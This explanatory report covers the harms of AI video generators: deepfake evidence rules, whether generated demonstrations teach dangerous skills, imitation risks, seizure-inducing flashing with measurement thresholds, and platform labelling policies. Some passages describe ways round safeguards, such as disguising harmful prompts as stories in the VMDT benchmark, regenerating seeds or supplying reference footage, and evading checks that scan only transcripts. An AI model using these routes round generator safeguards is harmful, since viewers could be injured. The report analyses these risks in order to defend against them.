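The committee has kept this draft in reserve, ready for quick adoption, because it has found few examples of courts facing the problem. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 reported dealing with deepfake issues, but this is weak reassurance because judges can report only the fakes that somebody suspected. Still, Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarises law professor Jeffrey Bellin's argument that existing rules already allow courts to deter and detect forgeries, including those made with AI.

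The other draft, Rule 707, covers openly acknowledged AI output that a party offers without an expert, such as a program's opinion that two works of art are similar. It would hold that output to the reliability standards for expert testimony. The rule could affect video cases if someone wanted to show a jury a deepfake detector's score. The committee published a version for comment in August 2025, then revised the text in May 2026 and postponed a decision in response to objections. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* refers to a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

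Wilbur (2026) reported in early November that Ontario was going ahead with draft civil rules covering both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes (*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

### Whether courts need a rule for video alone

The best argument for a separate rule is that people give video more weight than other evidence. Nash and Wade's students were more likely to believe an accusation after seeing the clip, and the politicians' denials didn't work against video. If jurors accept a fake recording as real, it may be very hard to change their minds.

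A rule limited to video would miss fabricated text, images and audio. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the defence wanted to show the jury how easily someone could fake a text message. The court refused because the demonstration had no connection to the messages in the case, and the same reasoning would apply to a demonstration of deepfakes. A cloned voice on an answering machine can also incriminate someone. Draft Rule 901(c) sensibly covers text, images, audio and video.

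Courts and investigators should handle footage more carefully by asking for the original file and the complete recording, and finding out who has had them. Police should take a witness's account before showing any video, so that they can distinguish what the witness saw firsthand from what the video showed them. The same precaution makes sense for photographs, since edited stills distorted people's memories too.

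## Judging demonstrations of how to do something dangerous

People learn to mend bicycles and put on bandages from video every day, and they could learn a dangerous technique the same way, even if they knew a computer had made the clip. Fabricated footage, by contrast, misleads only people who believe it. A reviewer judging a demonstration has to decide whether watching the technique would give a viewer more than reading about it.

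### What words leave out

A bowline is a knot that makes a fixed loop at the end of a rope. Written instructions might tell a beginner to form a small loop, pass the end up through it, take the end round behind the rope and push it back down through the loop. These instructions are correct, but many beginners would still fail because they wouldn't know how to hold the small loop open, or whether the tangle in their hands was a mistake or a bowline that needed tightening. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what skilled people know but can't fully put into words.

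A video can supply some of this knowledge. It shows the grip, the direction of each turn and what the finished knot looks like, but the viewer still has to learn how hard to pull by practicing.

Chest compressions, which keep blood moving when someone's heart has stopped, are similar. Text can give the right depth for an adult (five to six centimetres) and rate (100 to 120 a minute). A video also shows the position of the hands, the straight arms and the rhythm, though a recorded beat would convey the rhythm just as well. Neither text nor video can teach someone how much force it takes to push a chest down five centimetres, which is why first-aid courses use manikins.

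### Moving pictures compared with stills

*Instructional animation versus static pictures* (Höffler and Leutner, 2007) combined 76 comparisons of learning from animations or videos with learning from still pictures, drawn from 26 studies. On average, people who learned from moving pictures scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than people who learned from still ones. If scores follow a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each group, the person who saw the moving version would do better about 60% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant in 53 of the 76 comparisons.

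The advantage was much larger for motor skills, at 1.06 standard deviations, or about 77 pairs in 100. This figure is weaker support for stricter rules on video instructions than its size suggests, because it comes from five comparisons in two papers, and each comparison involved only 30 or 40 people. In one paper, undergraduates learned to bandage a hand, and the advantages were 0.52 and 0.61. In the other, from 1973, military recruits learned to take a machine gun apart, and the advantages ranged from 1.10 to 1.44.

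Berney and Bétrancourt (2016), in *Does animation enhance learning?*, analysed 140 comparisons with 7,036 participants and found a smaller average advantage for moving pictures, 0.23. Moving pictures did better in 31% of the comparisons and stills in 10%, and the other 59% showed no significant difference. The analysis covered animations that explain how something works, such as a flushing cistern, and left out demonstrations of procedures, so it doesn't settle the question about motor skills. It also excluded both papers behind the figure of 1.06.

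When researchers later pooled 22 comparisons of hands-on tasks, the average advantage of moving pictures was only 0.18. The comparisons covered a wider range of tasks, such as writing unfamiliar characters and finding faults in an engine, and the results varied greatly. Video was far better than stills for teaching people to tie knots, about as good for assembling Lego, and much worse for putting together a toy insect.

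One likely reason is that a photograph of a half-built Lego model shows nearly everything the builder needs for the next step, while a rope passes through positions that are hard to work out from before-and-after pictures. Stills also stay in view, so a learner can compare two steps side by side, whereas someone watching a video has to remember the earlier one. Arrows and highlighting may make stills more useful. In Höffler and Leutner's data, the advantage of animation was 0.33 when the stills had such cues and 0.47 when they didn't, though this difference could be due to chance.

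Berney and Bétrancourt found a clear benefit from animation only when learners could not control the pace, even though being able to pause and replay a video ought to remove some of its disadvantage. Most of the comparisons gave learners no control, so there is less evidence about clips that people can pause, as they normally could with a generated one.

A rule against dangerous instructions should cover captioned stills as well as video. How much motion adds depends on the technique, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that video is always more useful than stills.

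### The same words with and without a picture

Few of these studies compared a video with its soundtrack alone, but an experiment with defibrillators did. These devices shock a heart that has lost its normal rhythm, and they speak instructions to the user. Ettl, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of an Automated External Defibrillator With Additional Video Instructions*, analysed the performance of 445 first-year medical students who gave chest compressions to a manikin. All of them heard the device's spoken prompts. About half could also see its instruction video, and the others used the same device with the screen covered.

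The video didn't improve the overall quality of the compressions, and it may have made one part of the technique worse. The typical student who saw the video failed to let the chest rise fully after 40% of compressions, compared with 16% for the typical student who only heard the prompts. Yet the students who saw the video rated the instructions as clearer and more supportive.

This is good evidence that a picture can make people feel more capable without making them more capable, but weaker evidence that pictures don't teach. Almost everyone did badly, with a median score of 0.01 out of 1 in both groups, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. The students also had to follow the video while pushing, whereas someone studying a dangerous technique could watch the clip beforehand, as often as they liked.

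Other first-aid research is more favourable to video. ILCOR (2024), an international body that reviews resuscitation research, summarises a 2008 experiment with 85 people in which an animated demonstration led to more accurate hand positions and compression rates than a human dispatcher's voice. Yoosoof, Liyanage and colleagues (2022), in *Videos of demonstration versus text and image-based material for pre-skill conceptualisation*, studied 41 medical students preparing for a class on newborn resuscitation. According to *The role of digital teaching methods in supporting practical skills training*, a review of teaching in the health professions, students who prepared with narrated videos later performed the procedure significantly better than those who used slides with text and pictures. But the study was small and not fully randomised.

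Evidence from live video calls may not apply to finished clips, because a dispatcher guiding CPR by video can see the rescuer's mistakes and correct them. *Video-Assisted Versus Audio-Assisted Dispatcher Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation for Optimizing Compression Quality* (2025) combined 15 trials with 1,556 people and found that guidance by video call improved the rate of compressions more than guidance by voice alone, but did not significantly improve their depth.

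### What novices in a laboratory found helpful

The most direct evidence about dangerous skills comes from a trial run by Active Site, an American research organisation, and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The materials were safe, but the researchers chose the tasks because similar skills could help someone make a virus. Half the participants could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use leading chatbots of the time.

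Access to chatbots made no significant difference to how many people completed the three core tasks (5.2% with chatbots and 6.6% without). Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. The researchers suggest that demonstrations may be better than text for teaching people how to keep samples sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy.

That explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. Everyone had access to YouTube, so there was no comparison group without video. Helpfulness ratings don't measure performance either, as the defibrillator experiment showed. In the cell-growing task, 55% of the people without chatbots succeeded, even though novices usually learn such skills from an experienced colleague. Videos may have taken the colleague's place, or the task may require less tacit knowledge than people think.

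The result still matters to a company that makes both chatbots and video generators. If its chatbot gives novices little practical help, the company can't conclude that its video generator would also give them little, because the generator might supply the kind of demonstration that text lacks.

### Whether generated demonstrations are correct

In the studies described so far, the people who made the demonstrations presumably knew how to do the task. A video generator has learned to make footage that looks plausible, but the method it shows may not work. When OpenAI announced Sora 2, it said that in earlier models the ball might jump to the hoop after a basketball player missed a shot, whereas Sora 2 could show it bouncing off the backboard. The earlier error would be especially misleading in an instruction video, because a generator asked for a successful result may show one even though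 the movements before it would never have produced it.

Early tests found many such errors. For *VideoPhy-2* (2025), Bansal and colleagues had people check whether generated clips of everyday actions matched the prompt and obeyed ordinary physics. On the harder actions, the best model's clips did both only 22% of the time. *How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?* (2025) asked surgeons to rate Google's Veo 3 on how it continued footage of real operations. The surgeons found the images convincing but gave much lower marks for how the instruments moved, how the tissue responded and whether the actions made surgical sense.

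Companies have replaced the generators in both studies with better ones, but the newer ones still make procedural mistakes. Kling 4.0, for example, left a step out of a dance, and a similar omission could ruin a procedure. None of these tests measured whether someone who copied the clip would succeed, which is what a reviewer most needs to know. A reviewer can't judge this by how realistic the clip looks, because current generators can make a wrong technique look genuine.

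Errors in a demonstration make it less useful to someone who wants to hurt other people, but more dangerous to someone who copies it in good faith. For example, a user might ask for a video about changing a car wheel and get one in which a person reaches under a car supported only by a jack. Even if the narration is correct, a viewer who copies what the person does could die.

A malicious user can also keep trying new seeds until one clip gets the technique right. But the user has to recognise the correct technique to choose that clip. A novice often can't, and someone who can has less to learn from it. This gives some protection against complete beginners, but little against people with partial knowledge, who could compare the clips with real footage or a textbook.

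Reference material weakens the protection further, because a user could supply a video of a real demonstration and ask for the same movements with a different person in a different room. A company therefore shouldn't rely on its generator's mistakes to make dangerous demonstrations harmless, especially since it is trying to fix those mistakes in the next version.

### When the danger is that people will copy it

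Many stunts require hardly any instruction. A video of someone jumping off a shed roof into a paddling pool adds little to a viewer's ability to do it, but it shows the person landing, laughing and climbing out unhurt. Real footage of a stunt at least shows that one person survived it, while a generated clip may show a stunt that nobody has ever tried.

Children copy what they see on film. In 1963, Albert Bandura and colleagues reported that nursery-school children who watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll imitated the aggression about as much as children who saw the adult in person. The experiment didn't test a written version, so it doesn't show that film is more dangerous than text. The doll was also made to be hit, so the experiment doesn't show that children would copy something that might hurt them.

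Depictions of suicide and self-harm need particular care. The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide: a resource for filmmakers and others working on stage and screen* (2019) advises against showing the act or the method. It recommends telling stories in which people cope with their problems and get help, and consulting suicide prevention experts.

The evidence about individual productions is harder to interpret. After Netflix released *13 Reasons Why* in 2017, Bridge and colleagues found that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 17 was about 29% higher than expected in the following month. Daniel Romer reanalysed the data and found no clear effect on girls, while the increase among boys seemed to have begun before the release. Neither analysis could separate the effect of the series' suicide scene, which Netflix removed in 2019, from the effect of the rest of the series or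 its publicity.

Imitative suicide can occur without exposure to video. Researchers call it the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel, and the World Health Organization advises journalists not to describe suicide methods. A rule against presenting methods should therefore cover text and still images too. A video generator should refuse to show a method but allow scenes about distress, support and recovery.

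YouTube prohibits challenges that pose an imminent risk of serious injury, but takes context into account. It says a news report about choking games may be acceptable, but clips from the report posted without that context might not be. Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires platforms to protect children from content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for" a stunt likely to cause serious injury. This wording applies equally to text and video. It also covers a clip that encourages a stunt without explaining how to do it, which a rule limited to instructions would miss.

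How closely the scene resembles the viewer's own life also matters. A clip of a teenager in ordinary clothes leaping between garden sheds could be more dangerous than one of a superhero leaping between skyscrapers. The teenager's jump is smaller, but it is much easier to copy, because the superhero has powers and surroundings that no child has.

### The transcript test

For clips that show a technique, a reviewer can ask what a viewer could do after watching that they couldn't do after reading the transcript. The answer should be a specific ability, such as "hold the loop open while passing the rope through it". Saying that the video is "more vivid" isn't enough. Harmless examples show how the answers can differ:

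| Clip | What the transcript would enable | What the picture adds |
|---|---|---|
| A presenter explains a bowline with her hands out of view | An attempt at the knot | No new ability |
| Hands tie a bowline while a voice reads a poem | Nothing | Most of what a beginner needs |
| A trainer explains and demonstrates chest compressions | The right depth and rate | Hand and arm position |
| A boy jumps off a shed and lands laughing | Nothing, as nobody explains the jump | Little ability, but encouragement to try |

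The reviewer should start with the words. If the transcript alone would break the rules for text, the clip breaks them too, even if the picture shows only someone at a desk. If the words are harmless, the reviewer should look for actions that a viewer could learn from the picture. The clip with the poem shows why a system that scans only transcripts would be easy to evade.

A silent clip has an empty transcript, so under the test everything a viewer learns will count as coming from the picture. To find out whether motion matters, the reviewer should also consider a careful written account of the actions and a set of captioned stills. Video needs a separate rule only if the written account and the stills would both be acceptable but the movement teaches something dangerous.

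Reviewers usually can't tell whether a specialised technique is correct, and they shouldn't try it or search for better instructions to find out. They should pass serious cases to someone qualified. Until that person has checked the clip, reviewers shouldn't approve it just because the technique looks wrong. They could be mistaken, and a viewer who copies a flawed technique could still get hurt.

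The test works badly for stunts and self-harm, as the boy on the shed shows. For these clips, the reviewer should ask whether the clip makes viewers more likely to try the act, and how badly they could be hurt. A warning or an age limit may be enough for a skateboard trick that could break a wrist. If a clip shows a technique that could kill many people, even a small improvement on the written instructions is a good reason to block it.

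## Checking for flashing images that can cause seizures

Flashing light can cause a seizure whatever the clip shows, so a checker has to measure the flashing itself. The harms discussed so far depend on how viewers interpret a clip.

### Photosensitive epilepsy and the *Pokémon* broadcast

People with photosensitive epilepsy can have seizures when they see flashing lights or bold, regular patterns. Jordan and Vanderheiden (2024), in *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, explain that a seizure starts when the flashing makes enough neurons in the visual part of the brain fire in rhythm. A larger flashing area is more dangerous because it stimulates more of the brain. Most patients are sensitive to 10 to 30 flashes a second, according to *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials*, but some react to as few as two.

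*Seizure triggered by flicker electroretinogram in a patient* cites an estimate that one person in 10,000 has the condition, rising to one in 4,000 between the ages of 5 and 24. If a clip reached a million people in this age group, about 250 of them would be susceptible.

Many people who are prone to these seizures wouldn't know it. On 16 December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which large areas of the screen alternated between red and blue 12 times a second for a few seconds. Jordan and Vanderheiden report that 685 children went to hospital, and that more than 10% of all viewers had symptoms such as headaches and dizziness. More people sought medical help after news reports showed the clip again that evening. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that 76% of those who had seizures had never had one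 before.

A warning before the episode would probably not have helped most of these viewers, since they had no reason to think it applied to them. Looking away isn't a reliable defence either, because people take at least 160 milliseconds to react to something they see, and a clip at 24 frames per second shows nearly four more frames in that time.

### The thresholds

The web and television have separate standards for flashing, with similar limits. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's technical standards, explains its rule for web pages in *Understanding SC 2.3.1 Three Flashes or Below Threshold (Level A)*. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, publishes the broadcast standard, BT.1702, whose current version is *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023).

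Both standards define a flash as the picture getting brighter and then darker, or the reverse. A sequence fails if these changes are big enough, the flashes are frequent enough and the flashing area is large enough, all at the same time.

| | Web guideline | Broadcast standard |
|---|---|---|
| Change in brightness | At least 10% of the maximum, if the darker picture is below 80% | At least 20 candelas per square metre, if the darker picture is below 160 |
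| Flashes | More than three in any one second | More than three in any one second |
| Area | More than 0.006 steradians, or a quarter of any 10-degree field of vision | More than a quarter of the screen |
| Red | A change to or from saturated red, with a large enough difference in colour | Any change to or from saturated red |

Screen brightness is measured in candelas per square metre. The broadcast standard uses an assumed white level of 200 for ordinary video, so limits of 10% and 80% of the maximum are the same as limits of 20 and 160. High dynamic range video can be much brighter, and when its darker picture is at 160 or above, the ITU counts a change of about one eighth.

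The red rule applies even if the brightness barely changes. In the *Pokémon* sequence, the red and blue differed by only 25 candelas per square metre, which is just above the current limit. W3C's working definition of a red flash requires one of the two colours to satisfy

$$\frac{R}{R+G+B} \ge 0.8,$$

where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the amounts of red, green and blue light. The two colours must also be more than 0.2 apart on a standard chart of colours. Pure red and a mid-grey of equal brightness meet both conditions, so a clip that alternates between them can fail although it would look steady in black and white.

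The area limits differ more than they seem to. A steradian measures how much of a viewer's field of vision something fills, which depends on the size of the screen and how far away it is. The broadcast limit suits a television across the room. On a 19-inch computer monitor at a normal distance, the web limit of 0.006 steradians is only about one thirty-eighth of the screen. Jordan and Vanderheiden modeled the strongest possible flashing on such a monitor. They estimated that, of the people who would react if the whole screen flashed, about 57% would still react at the broadcast limit and about 16% at the web limit. A company that runs a generator doesn't know what screen its customers will use, so it should apply the web limit.

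### A worked example at 24 frames a second

Suppose a generated clip fills the screen with light grey, then dark grey, over and over. The stored values are 200 and 50 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. To find the brightness, a program divides each value by 255 to get $c$ and converts it into an amount of light. For all but the darkest values, the formula is

$$C = \left(\frac{c+0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4}.$$

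It then combines the three colours into relative luminance, which runs from 0 for black to 1 for white:

$$L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B.$$

The light grey has a luminance of 0.58 and the dark grey 0.03. The difference of 0.55 is far above the limit of 0.10, so every switch counts as a change. The conversion matters because a larger step in stored value can produce a smaller change in luminance. Going from 200 to 220 changes the luminance by 0.14, which counts, but going from 50 to 100 changes it by just under 0.10, which is below the limit.

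The result now depends on how often the clip switches:

| Frames before each switch | Changes per second | Flashes per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 6 | Fails |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | Fails |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | Passes, at the limit |

The clip that switches every four frames is already at the limit. A viewer who played it at one and a half times normal speed would see four and a half flashes a second, which is over the limit.

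A checker that samples one frame per second can't detect the flashing in either the two-frame or the four-frame version. The samples are 24 frames apart, and the pattern repeats every four frames in one version and every eight in the other, so every sample is the same shade of grey and the clip looks like a still picture. Even with a less regular pattern, one sample per second can reveal at most one change per second, while a failing sequence has at least seven.

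The program has to measure every frame, because sampling more often doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Eight evenly spaced samples per second from the fastest version would show two flashes a second instead of six, and the clip would seem to pass.

A frame checker would find nothing wrong even if it checked every frame, because each one is a harmless plain grey picture. The shuffle test wouldn't help either, because this clip is just as dangerous in reverse and may still flash when shuffled.

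### How much a pass proves

A program can do this calculation without interpreting what the clip shows. It applies the same arithmetic to footage of a nightclub, a thunderstorm or a grey rectangle, and needs no judge model or written description. It can run before anyone watches the clip, which protects reviewers.

No guideline specifies how quickly a change must happen to count as part of a flash, so programmers have to choose a limit. A program that compares only neighbouring frames could miss a change spread over two of them, while one that compares frames too far apart could count a slow fade as a flash. Jordan and Vanderheiden suggest counting changes that take up to 66 milliseconds, but they acknowledge that no experiments on photosensitive epilepsy have tested this figure. Two carefully written programs could therefore give different results for a borderline clip.

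A pass also doesn't make a clip safe for everyone. In tests with a bright flashing lamp, about 3% of photosensitive patients responded to three flashes a second, compared with 11% at five. The ITU warns that flashing may be risky if it continues for more than five seconds, even within the limits. It has a separate rule for patterns with more than five pairs of light and dark stripes, which can be harmful even when they don't move. An image generator could therefore create some of this danger in a still image.

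Still, the limits seem to help. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* notes that seizures attributed to television fell in Japan after the rules came in, though this doesn't prove the rules were the cause. But *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri, 2026) argues that short videos and virtual reality headsets produce stimuli that no one writing broadcasting codes foresaw, and that researchers lack good long-term data on children's screen use and seizures. This is a reason to treat the limits as a minimum.

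### What the VMDT benchmark found

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark or standard set of tests for video models, covers flashing. One of its 13 categories of unsafe content for generators is "physical harm", which covers clips that could injure a viewer, most notably by triggering photosensitive epilepsy. The researchers tested seven generators with some prompts that asked for harmful clips directly and others that disguised the request, for example as part of a story.

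They concluded all seven models were unsafe in this category. The four open models refused nothing. The commercial generators Luma and Nova Reel blocked many requests for sexual content but let through most requests in the physical harm category.

This is good evidence that the generators accepted such requests, but weak evidence that the clips could cause seizures. The researchers took ten evenly spaced frames from each clip and had the AI model GPT-4o judge whether they showed harmful content. That is one frame per second for a ten-second clip and two per second for a five-second one. From those frames, GPT-4o might recognise a strobe light or detect that some frames were much brighter than others, but it couldn't count the flashes. Potter and colleagues themselves describe rapid flashing as undetectable in static frames. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's decisions 77% of the time in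 this category, compared with about 86% overall.

The judge, GPT-4o, could have made mistakes in both directions. If a prompt for a strobing dance floor produced a clip with slow, gentle lighting, GPT-4o might still have called it harmful because of what it depicted. It might also have missed a clip that flashed ten times a second but looked steady in the sampled frames. A program could easily have measured every frame of the same clips and counted how many exceeded the limits. The generators have also changed a lot since the test, so its results are a poor guide to current ones.

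### Sending flashing images to hurt someone

People have used flashing images to attack others. In 2008, attackers posted flashing animations on forums run by the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity. The journalist Kurt Eichenwald had a seizure after opening a Twitter message that contained a flashing image and a threat. In Britain, Zach, an eight-year-old boy with epilepsy, was raising money for the Epilepsy Society when people flooded the charity's profile with flashing pictures. He was unharmed, but others reported seizures, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law.

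The resulting offence, often called Zach's law, is in section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* and has applied in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 31 January 2024. A person commits it if they send flashing images electronically, without a reasonable excuse, intending to harm someone with epilepsy. The sender must either be able to foresee that someone with epilepsy would see the images, or believe that someone they know or suspect to have epilepsy might see them. Harm includes alarm and distress as well as seizures, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone had a seizure. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

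The Act defines flashing images as images that risk causing a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy. It gives no numerical limits, so a clip that passes the web guideline could in principle still meet this definition. A person also commits an offence if they show flashing images on a device to someone they know or suspect has epilepsy, and intend harm.

This law does little about accidents. Someone who posts a music video without realising that it flashes doesn't intend to harm anyone, and section 183 doesn't treat an internet service as the sender of the messages it carries. For AI video generators, accidents are probably a larger problem than deliberate attacks. An attacker can make a dangerous animation without AI by alternating two pictures, but an ordinary user might ask for a lightning storm or a fast-cut advertisement and receive a clip that flashes. The ITU applies the same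 limits to rapid cuts as to flashing lights.

### Whether generators run the check

Broadcasters have had software to check for flashing images that can cause seizures since 2001, when the Harding Flash and Pattern Analyzer came out. Before that, checking one minute of suspect footage by hand could take a person 30 to 60 minutes. A free program, the Photosensitive Epilepsy Analysis Tool, does a similar job for web content. Apple and Electronic Arts released open-source tools in 2023, though neither strictly follows any of the international standards. Jordan and Vanderheiden also report that TikTok automatically screens uploaded videos and lets users skip those it flags.

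There is less evidence that developers of video generators check for flashing. OpenAI's system card for Sora 2 doesn't mention flashing or seizures among its checks or test results. OpenAI may have run a check without publishing it, and the card isn't evidence of what other companies do. But customers shouldn't assume that a generator measures flashing unless its developer says so and names the limits it uses.

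The company running a generator is well placed to check for flashing, because it has every frame before anyone else sees the clip. It should measure the clip as it would appear at full screen. If the clip might loop, the company should measure it while looping, since the jump from the last frame to the first can add another change.

A clip that fails can sometimes be edited instead of blocked. W3C gives the example of a film scene edited so that its lightning flashes no more than three times in any second. A generator could similarly slow the flashes, reduce their contrast or confine them to a small part of the picture, then measure the new version before delivering it.

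## Writing the rules: one policy for every medium or a separate one for video

Someone writing the rules for a generator or a platform can write one rule for each harm and apply it to every medium, or write a separate policy for video. Most of the harms can occur in any medium, but a limit on flashing only makes sense for moving pictures.

### The case for each approach

A single policy is harder to evade. If a rule forbids only videos that show someone drugging a drink, a user can post the same scene as a slideshow. Cao and colleagues' experiment suggests that the slideshow would keep most of the harm.

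What counts as a video can also be unclear. A two-second animated picture might count, and so might photographs with a voiceover. The European Commission (2026) had to explain in its guidelines on AI labelling that virtual reality can count as video, since it is also a sequence of images over time. A policy that names the harm rather than the medium avoids most of these questions.

One argument for a separate video policy is that a general rule can cover video without giving reviewers much help in judging it. The rule "No graphic violence" includes no instruction to watch to the end, turn the sound on or consider how long a beating lasts. A reviewer used to photographs may pause the clip at its worst frame and judge only that. A company may also want stricter rules where video is more convincing. For example, it might let users write satire about a politician but refuse to generate realistic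 footage of her. Video also needs some rules, such as those on flashing images and live impersonation, that have no equivalent for text or stills.

These arguments are mostly compatible, because the case for one policy is mainly about what the rules forbid, while the case for a separate policy is mostly about how strictly a company applies them and how reviewers check for violations. Repeating every prohibition in a separate video policy would gain little, and the two versions could become inconsistent. This happened to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, with a single policy that it published in two places. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts, found that the two versions differed in reasoning and wording.

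### How Meta's rule missed a misleading video

Meta, then called Facebook, announced that policy in January 2020. The company would remove a video if it was both the product of AI that merged, replaced or superimposed content and likely to mislead an average person into thinking that someone had said words they didn't say. The policy exempted parody, satire and videos edited only to leave out words or change their order.

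The rule was narrow even for its time. In 2019, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had spread on Facebook with her speech slowed to about three-quarters of its normal speed so that she sounded drunk. The new rule would not have covered it, because nobody had used AI or made her appear to say anything she hadn't said.

A case involving President Joe Biden exposed the gap. In October 2022 he went to vote with his adult granddaughter, who was voting for the first time. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers. He placed hers above her chest, where she had told him to, and then kissed her on the cheek. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second version of the footage that repeated the moment his hand touched her, making it look as if he was groping her. The caption called him a paedophile.

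Another user reported the post as hate speech. Meta's system closed the report without a review, and after an appeal a human reviewer left the post up. The user then took the case to the Oversight Board, which agreed in February 2024 that the post didn't break the policy, because the editor hadn't used AI and the clip altered Biden's actions rather than his speech. The Board also thought the loop was too obvious to mislead the average user.

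But the Board called the policy incoherent and criticised Meta for focusing on how people made a video instead of the harm it could do. Its co-chair Michael McConnell was particularly worried that the policy did not cover fake audio, which he considered one of the most potent forms of election disinformation. Applying the 2020 rule to several ways of misleading people about a politician shows how much it left out:

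| What someone posts | Covered by the 2020 rule? |
|---|---|
| AI video of her saying invented words | Yes |
| The same words in a cloned voice, without a picture | No |
| Silent AI video of her taking a bribe | No |
| Real footage, looped so that she seems to grope someone | No |
| Real answers, reordered to fit different questions | No |

Meta wrote a rule specifically for video, but the rule didn't cover changes to speed, repetition or order, which are some of the simplest ways to make a video misleading. So a separate rule for video may still not cover the ways that changes in timing can mislead.

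A rule tied to a technique is also hard to enforce, because the reviewer has to find out how someone made the clip. That was easier in 2020, when AI fakes often had visible flaws. Viewers and detectors now both miss many fakes, so a reviewer may never find out whether a clip was made with AI.

Meta's caution is defensible, because removing a post is a severe step and people routinely edit videos to make jokes or save time. A rule that removed every misleading edit would take down a great deal of harmless material. The Board accepted this concern. It asked Meta to cover audio, actions and every editing technique, but to label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it. Labelling is a milder penalty than removal, which makes a broad rule easier to justify.

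### What Meta changed

Under a new approach announced in April 2024, Meta began labelling a wider range of video, audio and images in May. In July it stopped removing posts solely under the old policy, but it still removed manipulated media that broke other rules, such as those on bullying or interference with voting. Meta changed the label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs with minor edits.

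The change fixed only part of the problem. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) explains that the company added labels when it detected standard AI image indicators or when people disclosed that they were uploading AI content. The Biden clip would have met neither condition. Meta reserved a more prominent label for digitally altered media that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter, which could include media edited without AI, but the standard label still depended on whether someone had used AI.

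Meta's figures show how many labels it displayed, but are little help in judging their effect. Over 29 days in October 2024, the label appeared on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook. Meta recorded more than 380 billion views of the label, and people clicked on it or took some other action about 26 million times, or roughly once in every 15,000 views. Meta counted a view whenever the label loaded, whether or not anyone noticed it. Many people could also have read the label without clicking, so the low rate doesn't mean they ignored it.

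### The rules that developers publish

OpenAI gave the clearest reason for treating video differently when it cited Sora's realism, motion and sound. It said it had "tightened policies relative to image generation" but not which ones, so outsiders cannot check whether each change addresses something that motion or sound adds.

OpenAI also used one set of usage policies for all its products. It scanned Sora's feed against them and added stricter limits for certain uses of video. This is a sensible arrangement. According to the *Sora System Card* (2024), the company refused to animate a picture that contained someone under 18 in the first Sora product. It could still make a video of a child described only in text, but with much stricter thresholds for sexual content, violence and self-harm. The difference makes sense because an uploaded picture may show a real child.

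Rules for video can be looser too. Artists who tried Sora early persuaded OpenAI that a storytelling tool needed more flexibility on some sensitive subjects than a general assistant like ChatGPT. A filmmaker, for example, may need a convincing murder scene.

OpenAI also considered it neither practical nor advisable to prevent every clip that might be harmful in some context. Its example was a protest scene, which could belong in a film or become disinformation if someone presented it as news. A generator's rules should therefore focus on what the company can judge from the request and the clip, and leave false captions to the platform.

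Other companies have relied mainly on general rules. The December 2024 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids impersonating someone to deceive people and creating intimate imagery without consent. It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic uses. These rules apply across Google's generative AI products, and they would cover most of the false likenesses that a video rule needs to address.

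xAI's acceptable use policy already banned depicting people's likenesses in a pornographic manner when Grok produced its topless clip of Taylor Swift. A separate video policy with the same ban would not have prevented it, because the failure was in the product and its filters. Before rewriting a policy after an incident like this, a company should find out whether the policy was at fault at all.

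TikTok wrote one rule for several media even though nearly all its content is video. Its 2025 community guidelines required users to label realistic AI images, audio and video. They also prohibited some fakes even with a label, such as those that falsely showed a crisis or appeared to come from a reputable news organisation.

### What counts as a deep fake in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses one definition of a deep fake for pictures, sound and video. A deep fake is AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Act requires deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally, to disclose that any deep fake they make is artificial.

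The definition fills two of the gaps in Meta's old rule by including audio and events. It also covers more than real people and places, because the European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented dam collapsing could therefore qualify, but a video of mice arguing about cheese would not.

The Commission also departs from Meta's old rule by rejecting the average viewer as the test. If a deployer can foresee that children or older people with little experience of AI will see a clip, it may be enough that the clip would mislead them, even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. But a realistic clip can be acceptable without a label if, in context, its audience wouldn't expect it to be authentic.

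The definition still covers only content made or altered with AI, so the looped Biden clip would fall outside it. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly closes this gap. Its list of measures that the largest platforms can take against serious risks includes prominent labels for misleading images, audio and video, whether or not they were made with AI.

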